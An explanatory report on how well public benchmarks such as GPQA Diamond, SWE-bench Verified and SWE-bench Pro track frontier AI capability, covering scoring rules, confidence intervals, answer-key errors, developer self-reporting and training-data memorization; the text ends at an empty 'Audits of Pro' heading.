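# How well public AI capability benchmarks track the frontier of model performance

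## What is a capability benchmark, and what would it mean for one to track the frontier?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers, which people use to compare models. A capability benchmark tests what a model can do, such as answering hard chemistry questions or repairing faulty software, not how safely or politely it behaves. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, traces the history of benchmarks from the late 1950s to chief executives quoting their company's result on MMLU to shareholders. MMLU is a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Several key provisions of the European Union's AI Act also refer to benchmarks (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*).

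Public benchmark scores are the main evidence that people outside the companies building AI models have of how capable the strongest models are. How good that evidence is depends on how a benchmark produces its score and what the score is being used to track.

### The parts of a benchmark

GPQA Diamond, for example, is a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects.

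Those 198 questions are a sample meant to represent a broader ability, such as scientific reasoning. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, warns that weak links between tasks and abilities lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected research.

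Each task needs a standard of correctness. On GPQA Diamond, the standard is an answer key with one right option out of four. A programming problem has many acceptable solutions, so SWE-bench Verified uses tests, which are small programs that run the model's code and check that it behaves correctly.

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory during the test. For a multiple-choice question, it can be little more than a template around the text. For a programming task, it has to let the model open files, edit them and run commands over many steps, usually inside a sealed computing environment. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, found that evaluators mostly write their own version of even a simple test like GPQA Diamond, with different prompts and settings. Two scores reported for the same benchmark may therefore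 come from slightly different tests.

The scoring rule turns answers into a number, most often the percentage of tasks solved. The details of the rule can affect the score considerably. In its runs of GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and under this rule an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15%, although blind guessing would earn 25%. Some rules count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which is different from measuring success on the first try. When no program can check the answer, evaluators often have another language model grade it.

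Many benchmarks publish all their tasks. Anyone can then inspect and rerun them, but the questions and answers can also end up in the data developers use to train new models. A held-out set avoids this by keeping test tasks from the public. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST opened a testing programme with datasets that model developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The drawback of held-out sets is that outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes.

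Finally, a human baseline is the score of a described group of people on the same tasks. Without one, it is hard to know whether a model's score of 60% is impressive. The description matters as much as the figure, since specialists with internet access would score very differently from students without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, therefore calls for the number of participants, their qualifications and resources, and how the testers recruited them. NIST notes that many evaluations have no relevant human baseline.

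### The frontier and the public frontier

The frontier is the highest capability of any existing model, released or not. The public frontier is the highest capability of any model that outsiders can use and test. Only the former includes internal models, which a developer has trained and may already use for its own work but has not released.

Independent testers can measure only the public frontier. For the benchmarks it administers, Epoch AI publishes results only for models it can run itself, so it has none for models that developers keep internal. A developer can run a public benchmark on its internal model and announce the score, but outsiders have to trust the developer's report. Even with a flawless benchmark, they would have to estimate the gap between the public and internal frontiers from other evidence.

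### Four senses of tracking

"Tracking" can mean at least four things, and a benchmark may manage one of them while failing at another.

In the most modest sense, a benchmark tracks the frontier if more capable models get higher scores. The evidence from image recognition is encouraging. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to differ from ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, in almost everything except size. When they retrained the important models of the ImageNet era on it, the ranking was the same, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay. Rankings of language models are less certain, the essay cautions, because nobody outside the developer knows what was in the training data. A weaker model can outscore a stronger one if it has seen more material resembling the test.

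Measuring the size of the gap between models is a stricter requirement than ranking them, because the difference in scores has to reflect the difference in capability. According to the same essay, accuracy figures, unlike rankings, do not carry over between even similar datasets. A ten-point lead may therefore reflect the choice of questions rather than show that one model is "much better".

A benchmark is timely if its score changes when capability changes. It can miss real progress if it is too hard or too easy for the models being tested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. OpenAI's later reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything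 right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense that is now easy.

The last sense is the upper bound, where a benchmark shows what no model can yet do. Policymakers often want this from a low score, but it is the hardest thing to establish. A low score shows that a particular model failed in a particular harness on a particular computing budget. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that testers who put too little effort into elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance, will underestimate abilities that the model has but does not display under default settings. Yi-34B-Chat's 15% is a small example, since the model lost marks for its formatting. An upper bound must also hold for internal models, whereas testers can check order,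 size and timeliness using public models alone.

### How precise a score is

Even a perfectly run test has some luck in it, because other questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

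SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If one repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate on the pool.

A score of 95% on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/198), or about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 points, which gives an interval of about ±3.5 points.

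The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because chance affects both. The standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). With SWE-bench Verified scores of 80% and 84%, the 95% interval around the four-point gap extends nearly five points each way, so the headline scores alone don't establish which model is better. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task. Models tend to find the same tasks hard, and the variation they share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the interval shrinks to about 3.4 points each way and the gap is distinguishable from zero. This method requires published results for every task, which headline tables do not give.

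Running the test several times also helps, but it cannot remove the luck in the choice of questions. For a 198-question test with one answer per question, and under some plausible assumptions about difficulty, Miller estimates that the smallest gap a tester could expect to detect four times out of five is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, it falls to 7.5 points.

Whether that luck should count depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, performance on the benchmark's exact questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on all questions like them. The simple standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark's questions but not across the wider population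 of questions. Anyone who uses a score as a sign of capability wants generalized accuracy, with its larger uncertainty.

The formula is less reliable for small tests and for scores near 100%, where the best models now score. When a model gets everything right, p(1 − p) is zero and the formula implies perfect certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which still works near 0% and 100%. For a perfect score on GPQA Diamond, the Wilson interval runs from about 98.1% to 100%. For 188 correct answers out of 198, it runs from 91.0% to 97.2%, compared with 91.9% to 98.0% for the simple formula.

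The other weak spot is the assumption that questions are independent. SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks come from only 12 software repositories, and a model that solves one task from a repository is slightly more likely to solve another from the same repository. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this in 129 public submissions and found that differences between repositories typically account for about 3.4% of the variation in outcomes. This small effect accumulates over dozens of tasks per repository. If one treats the 12 repositories as a sample of software in general and assumes they are equal in size, the textbook correction multiplies the standard error by about 1.5, from 1.8 points to roughly 2.8. The repositories actually vary greatly in size, so the true correction is probably larger.

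None of this covers errors from how the test was run. Epoch AI measured a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on GPQA Diamond, plus or minus 3 points, while the reported figure was 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings.

### From scores to ability

The standard error is in percentage points of score. To discuss the frontier one needs some link between score and ability, and the usual one is an S-shaped curve from educational testing, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* also uses for its capability index (one number per model, estimated from many benchmarks):

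score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on a common scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope a sets how quickly the score rises around that point. The curve has this shape because every model scores about 0% on a test that is far too hard and about 100% on one that is far too easy, and in between the score rises roughly in line with ability.

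With a = 1, one extra unit of ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. The table shows these gains alongside the standard error of a 198-question test.

| Ability minus difficulty (C − D) | Expected score | Gain from one more unit of ability | Standard error, 198 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 23 points | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 73% | 15 points | 3.2 points |
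| 2 | 88% | 7 points | 2.3 points |
| 3 | 95% | 3 points | 1.5 points |

Near the top of the scale, the standard error shrinks, but the score gain from a given improvement in ability shrinks faster, so the improvement is harder to detect. A one-unit improvement in ability raises the score by more than six standard errors in the middle of the scale, but by only about two at 95%. A three-point gap between two models near the ceiling may therefore reflect a large difference in ability or none.

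*A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, uses an error bar on ability to express the same thing. It estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would fix a model's place on Epoch AI's index to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within 4. The post probably overstates this fivefold loss of precision, because it assumes that scores are equally noisy along the whole curve, though it acknowledges that they vary less at the ends. Random variation in which questions are drawn would alone make the error on ability about 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%.

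Scores on real tests also depart from the curve at both ends. Guessing alone yields about 25% on a four-option test, and mistakes in the test can keep even an excellent model below 100%, as Ho and colleagues note. They also suspect they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where nearly all scores are still on the flat lower part of the curve and give little information about where the steep part begins.

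Benchmark builders can partly choose the slope. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models of similar ability sharply, but only within a narrow band. A mixture of easy and hard questions covers a wider band less precisely. Epoch AI gives two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty as examples. A model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The index places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a gain of that size could take a model through most of ARC-AGI's useful range but not WeirdML's.

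Drawing the curve also requires assuming that a single number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues concede is untrue. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Two benchmarks can therefore rank the same models differently even if both accurately measure the skills they test.

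## What does GPQA Diamond measure, and what can its scores still show?

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions that David Rein and seven colleagues released in November 2023. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that passed their strictest checks, and it became a standard test for new AI models. The best models now answer 95% or more of its questions correctly, and their scores often differ by only a question or two.

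Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, includes a sample question on its *GPQA Diamond* benchmark page. The question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell the states apart. The energy of a state with lifetime τ is uncertain by roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the shorter-lived state, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. Someone who knows this principle can answer in a minute with a rough calculation, but someone who doesn't will struggle even to know what to look up.

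### How the questions were written and chosen

According to a post by one of GPQA's creators on a New York University website, the team paid specialists almost $100 an hour on average to write questions in their own field. A second specialist in that field tried to answer each question and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it once. A third specialist then tried the question, as did three skilled people from other fields, who could use the web freely. The creator's rough budget was two hours of paid time per question, and the whole project cost about $120,000.

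The team then selected questions for Diamond using two conditions. The first was that both specialists who checked the question answered correctly, or that one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Summaries of the benchmark often leave out the latter case. The second condition, according to Vals AI, was that no more than one of the three non-specialists answered correctly.

"Google-proof" therefore meant only that the questions were hard for people searching outside their own field in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that these non-specialists spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right. Blind guessing would have earned 25%. The result does not show that the answers were missing from the web, or that the questions would be equally hard for a model trained on much of the scientific literature.

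### What human experts scored

Published accounts put expert accuracy at 65%, 70% or 74%. These figures come from different questions and, in one case, from different people.

The 65% is the checking specialists' score on all submitted questions, before any filtering. The team read the specialists' comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist had admitted to a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement adds a quarter of the remaining 35 points, which gives 74%. The 74% is therefore an estimate of the share of questions with an answer that experts can agree on, and it overstates how well an expert does on the test.

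Neither the specialists' 65% nor the non-specialists' 34% describes Diamond. The team picked the Diamond questions largely because the specialists had answered them correctly, so that selection would inflate the specialists' score on the subset. The non-specialists' score on Diamond cannot be as high as 34%, because at most one in three of them could be right on any question, which caps their score at about 33%. Artificial Analysis, another independent testing company, still lists both figures beside the 198 Diamond questions on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page.

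The figure of about 70% comes from a new group of experts with PhDs, whom OpenAI recruited to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). They scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, while OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3%. This is the best available baseline for Diamond, but it is a rough one because OpenAI did not report in its announcement how many experts took part, how long they had or whether they could search the web. OpenAI also cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

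### From 39% to 96%

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark was released, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). The table tracks scores from that point. Vals AI ran the five models in the middle of the table with its own method, so those scores are the easiest to compare with one another.

| Model | Date | Score on Diamond | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
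| GPT-4 | 2023 | 39% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | Vals AI |
| o1 | September 2024 (announced) | 73.2% | Vals AI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

The largest jump came with o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Greg Burnham, Epoch AI's head of benchmarking, argues in the group's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that GPQA "was only really saturated in winter of 2025", two years after its release. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. Burnham considers two years impressive, since some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were saturated as soon as o1 came out, and he credits the expensive checking. Vals AI has since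 archived GPQA as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

The final Vals AI leaderboard, dated 1 September 2026, has Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70%. The gap between first and second is half a question out of 198, which is presumably possible because Vals AI averages scores over two versions of the prompt.

The leader's score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, by the formula in the previous section. On headline scores alone, another model would have to trail by about five points for us to conclude that it is worse, and none of the next 23 models on the list is that far behind. Comparing the models question by question could detect smaller gaps, but with the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, 16 rivals would still be statistically indistinguishable from the leader. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores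 a point higher than Claude Fable 5.1 at less than a tenth of the price per token, but a point is only two questions, which is no reason to think the cheaper model is more capable.

The newest scores from Artificial Analysis are just as close together. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% at one effort setting and 96.1% at another, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%.

The benchmark also no longer promptly shows progress among the best models. No model that Vals AI tested in the six months after February 2026 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on it. If some of those models were better at science, their scores had almost no room to rise.

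Large gaps lower in the rankings are still informative. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model by current standards, scores 88.9% on the Vals AI list, nearly 16 points above o1, the first model to outscore OpenAI's experts. The gap is about four standard errors, which is good evidence that a small model now does better on such questions than o1 did. A surprisingly low score is harder to interpret because the test settings may have caused it. *The Metanym Game* (2026) capped answers at 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), and Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 82 of the 198 questions right, mainly because the cap cut off its answers.

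### Errors in the answer key

Some of the questions that top models still miss may be broken, with a wrong answer key or wording that allows no single right answer. A GPQA creator, writing for NYU, was confident that some questions were broken. Two specialists can agree with a question's writer for the wrong reasons, and specialists agreed with the writers on only 74% of the unfiltered set. The creator therefore estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, probably near the top of that range.

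For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 20 experts, 17 of them with PhDs in relevant fields, to review worked solutions to all 198 questions. The experts disagreed with the question writers on seven questions, or 3.5%. This check was lenient, because it is easier to accept a given solution than to reach a different answer unaided, so the true number could well be higher.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for errors without using experts. They collected answers from 114 models and searched for questions on which stronger models agree with the answer key less often than weaker ones. Across the seven benchmarks they studied, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the questions with this pattern to be mislabelled or a matter of opinion. On Diamond they found six such questions among the 165 they analysed. One asks which of four genomics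 pitfalls are the most common sources of errors that are hard to spot. The key lists two of them, and the leading alternative answer adds a third. That looks like a question of judgement, but Land and Bikel did not have the expertise to settle it. They treated the key as correct and suggested that strong models may be falling for plausible wrong options. Their list can help identify questions to check, but it can't be used to count errors.

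If the seven disputed questions are broken, the effective ceiling, the highest score a perfect solver without inside knowledge would get, is 191 out of 198, or 96.5%. Guessing on those seven would raise the expected score to about 97.3%. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% is within about one question of that 96.5% ceiling. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed nine questions on Vals AI's run, and if those included the seven disputed ones, it got only two sound questions wrong.

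A much lower ceiling is harder to reconcile with the scores. If all six of Land and Bikel's questions were broken and none were among Recchia and colleagues' seven, the ceiling before lucky guesses would be 93.4%, and six models on the Vals AI list score above that. They may have been lucky, or some of the flagged questions may be fine. The GPQA creator raised a third possibility, that a model can learn to predict the mistakes question writers make. In one quantum-computing question, both the wording and a coefficient were wrong, yet a physicist who contacted the creator could still tell which option was meant to be correct. The creator argued that above the ceiling, better scores increasingly reflect this skill rather than better science. Seeing the published answers in training would also raise scores without better science.

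### Do developers overstate their scores?

The first public score for a new model usually comes from its developer, which has an interest in reporting a high one. Epoch AI compared developers' self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond with the results of its own runs. It chose the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and took the self-reported score from the developer's paper, blog post or documentation. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

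| Model | Self-reported | Epoch AI's run | Epoch AI's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
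| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% (third party) | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by its standard error. No model's result went beyond 1 in either direction, short of the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no sign of anyone asking a model the same question many times and reporting the majority answer as a single attempt, which can raise scores. In OpenAI's 2024 figures, GPT-4o scored 50.6% with single answers and 56.1% with a majority vote over 64 answers.

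This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but an overstatement would have had to be about four to six points to stand out. Six of the seven developers that reported their own figures gave higher scores than Epoch AI did, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. That could easily be chance. However, Epoch AI's standard errors are probably too wide for this comparison, because both sides used the same 198 questions and luck in the choice of questions affects both scores alike.

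Overstating a score by one point hardly mattered when the leading models were ten points apart, but on Vals AI's final list, one point separates first place from fourth. Including only one model per developer also leaves out awkward cases such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose ten-point gap was mentioned earlier.

### What the questions leave out

A high score on GPQA Diamond shows that a model can recall specialist knowledge, reason through a short problem and pick the right answer out of four. Burnham is "pretty sure" that this carries over to other questions of the same kind. In *VeRA* (2026), 16 models averaged 79.3% on the original questions and 79.4% on 871 variants of them, which fits that view. But language models validated the variants' answers, so this is only weak evidence that the 16 models hadn't memorized the originals.

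The single percentage also hides large differences between subjects. When o1 overtook OpenAI's experts, it scored 92.8% in physics, but its scores in biology (69.2%) and chemistry (64.7%) were no better than the experts' overall average. It scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics but less than eight points higher in biology. Physics questions probably reward long calculation more, while biology questions depend on whether the model knows the relevant fact.

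Every question is also short, self-contained and easy to grade, unlike most research. Results on OpenAI's newer benchmark, FrontierScience, give some idea of how much that matters. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA in late 2025. It scored 77% on FrontierScience's olympiad-style questions, which have short answers but aren't multiple choice. On 60 research tasks written by scientists, where an answer needs at least seven points out of ten to pass, it scored 25%.

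Part of that drop comes from OpenAI removing some tasks that its internal models could already solve. Still, a model could score 92% on GPQA and fail most research-style problems. Even in those, someone else has already framed the problem, and the model never has to think of a new hypothesis or run an experiment.

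## What do SWE-bench and its successors measure?

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks that test whether a model can fix reported problems in existing software. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported in a real project and a programmer later solved. The first version (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had 2,294 tasks, and the best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, later became a standard coding test for new models, and SWE-bench Pro followed in 2025 with longer tasks.

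### One task, step by step

The projects are on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project keeps its code in a repository. Users report problems in posts called issues, and programmers propose changes in pull requests, which the project's maintainers accept or reject.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's kernS function, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The issue contains little more than the error message and the code that triggers the crash.

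The model receives the issue and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, and must find the faulty code and write a patch, which is a set of edits to the files. The harness applies the patch and runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the programmer's fix. For this task, they check that kernS turns the text from the issue into the right expression. The pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, passed before the fix and must still pass afterwards, so they catch patches that break something else. The median task in the original SWE-bench has 51 of these regression tests. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

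The fail-to-pass tests come from the pull request that fixed the problem. Its author wrote them to check that particular fix, not every possible correct fix, and this causes many of the benchmark's faults.

### How 90,000 pull requests became 500 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that maintainers had accepted and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from fail to pass. None of these filters checked whether the issue contained enough information to write a fix that would pass the tests.

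Some SWE-bench issues don't include the information needed to pass the hidden tests. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether they had missed something. The solution passes the hidden test only if it warns that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the programmers chose in a later discussion. A model that sees only the issue has almost no chance of producing that wording.

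OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two faults: an issue that is too vague, and tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and dropped every task that scored 2 or 3 on either fault, along with tasks that had other serious problems. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as possible and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

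GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Verified contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. At least part of the gain therefore came from removing nearly impossible tasks, and the old scores had understated what the model could do.

### What the 500 tasks cover

All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are in Python. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Brand and Denain (2025), reports that nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites, and more than 80% from the five largest repositories. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks and feature requests 9%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

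Most of the tasks are also small. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 tasks and more than an hour for only 45, including three that would take over four hours. The original fixes changed an average of five lines for tasks in the shortest group and 14 for those estimated at 15 minutes to an hour. The time estimates may be too low. When METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four tasks from the shortest group, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The sample is tiny, though, and Brand and Denain note that the engineers may not have known the code.

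A high score is evidence that a model can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects. It is much weaker evidence that the model can design new software or work in a company's private code, and it doesn't show whether maintainers would accept the patches.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

By early 2026, the best published score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every reported problem.

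The reviewers found material faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5% of the 138), the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. The other seven (5.1%) had different faults.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of a codebase. The issue asks for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who made this change wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the test file imports that function by name, but the issue never mentions the name. If a model puts the same logic in a function with a different name, the test file crashes while loading and the model fails before any test checks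 the diagrams.

The tests for sympy-18199 are too broad because they cover bugs that the task description doesn't mention. The function nthroot_mod is meant to find numbers x such that xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p, but it misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The task description includes only this bug. The original pull request also fixed two others, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug they were told about but failed the tests for the other two.

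### The effective ceiling of Verified

If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a perfect solver without inside knowledge would score 418/500, or 83.6%. Several models have since scored well above that. The last four scores in the table come from R&D World (2026), which compiled them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with its models. The right-hand column shows how many of the 82 tasks a model must have passed even if it solved all 418 others.

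| Date | Model | Score on Verified | Faulty tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | 0 |
| About August 2025 | Best published | 74.9% | 0 |
| February 2026 | Best published | 80.9% | 0 |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 |
| By June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 52 |
| By June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 57 |
| By June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | about 60 |

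Claude Mythos 5 must have passed nearly three quarters of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty, so most of them cannot be strictly impossible. OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible" and acknowledged that some models might write a function called get_annotation. A strong model may use the style of the surrounding code to guess what the tests require. It may also reproduce the original fix from its training data, and OpenAI found signs of such memorization in every model it probed. The score doesn't distinguish good guesses from memorized fixes, so above 84%, a higher score may no longer mean better programming.

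Other audits of SWE-bench Verified produced different estimates of its ceiling. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the public leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. They estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used a broader definition of a fault than OpenAI did and found more faults. They asked two language models whether every reasonable correct fix would pass a task's tests, and counted the task as overspecified only if both models said no. On tasks already known from earlier evidence to be overspecified or sound, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 tasks in total, or 23% of the benchmark. In one, a Django form crashes on extremely large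 dates, and the test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns what the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

Such a task is unfair, but a model can still solve it by happening to make the choice that the test requires. The top 30 systems on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

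To check whether the failed patches were correct, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen only the unstated requirements in the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. But looser tests also let more bad patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 points, and 28 of them would change rank. These gains are an upper limit on how much the strict tests lower the systems' scores.

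Some tests also accept incorrect patches, which partly offsets this. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for Verified and found that about 20% of the patches accepted from the top 30 systems then failed. The effective ceiling does not correct for these wrongly accepted patches, because it accounts only for tasks whose tests reject correct ones.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, introduced that benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets. Nearly all published scores are for the 731 public tasks. Another 858 tasks are held out to check later whether models have become overfitted to the public ones.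 The remaining 276 come from the private code of start-ups.

SWE-bench Pro was built to avoid the known weaknesses of Verified. It leaves out fixes of ten lines or fewer, and the average solution changes 107 lines across 4.1 files. The public tasks cover Go and JavaScript or TypeScript as well as Python. Their code has copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The builders hoped this would keep the code out of commercial training data. People also rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements, including the names of any functions that the tests look for. These additions should have prevented failures like the one in pylint-4551, but they also changed what the benchmark measures, because a model given detailed requirements has less to work out for itself.

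OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro mainly because models seemed to have memorised less of it. None of the models OpenAI probed could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

In Deng and colleagues' initial tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score on the public tasks, at 43.6%. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of those from start-ups. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code, though models may also have been more familiar with the public projects. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 80.3% on the public set, according to R&D World.

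### Audits of Pro

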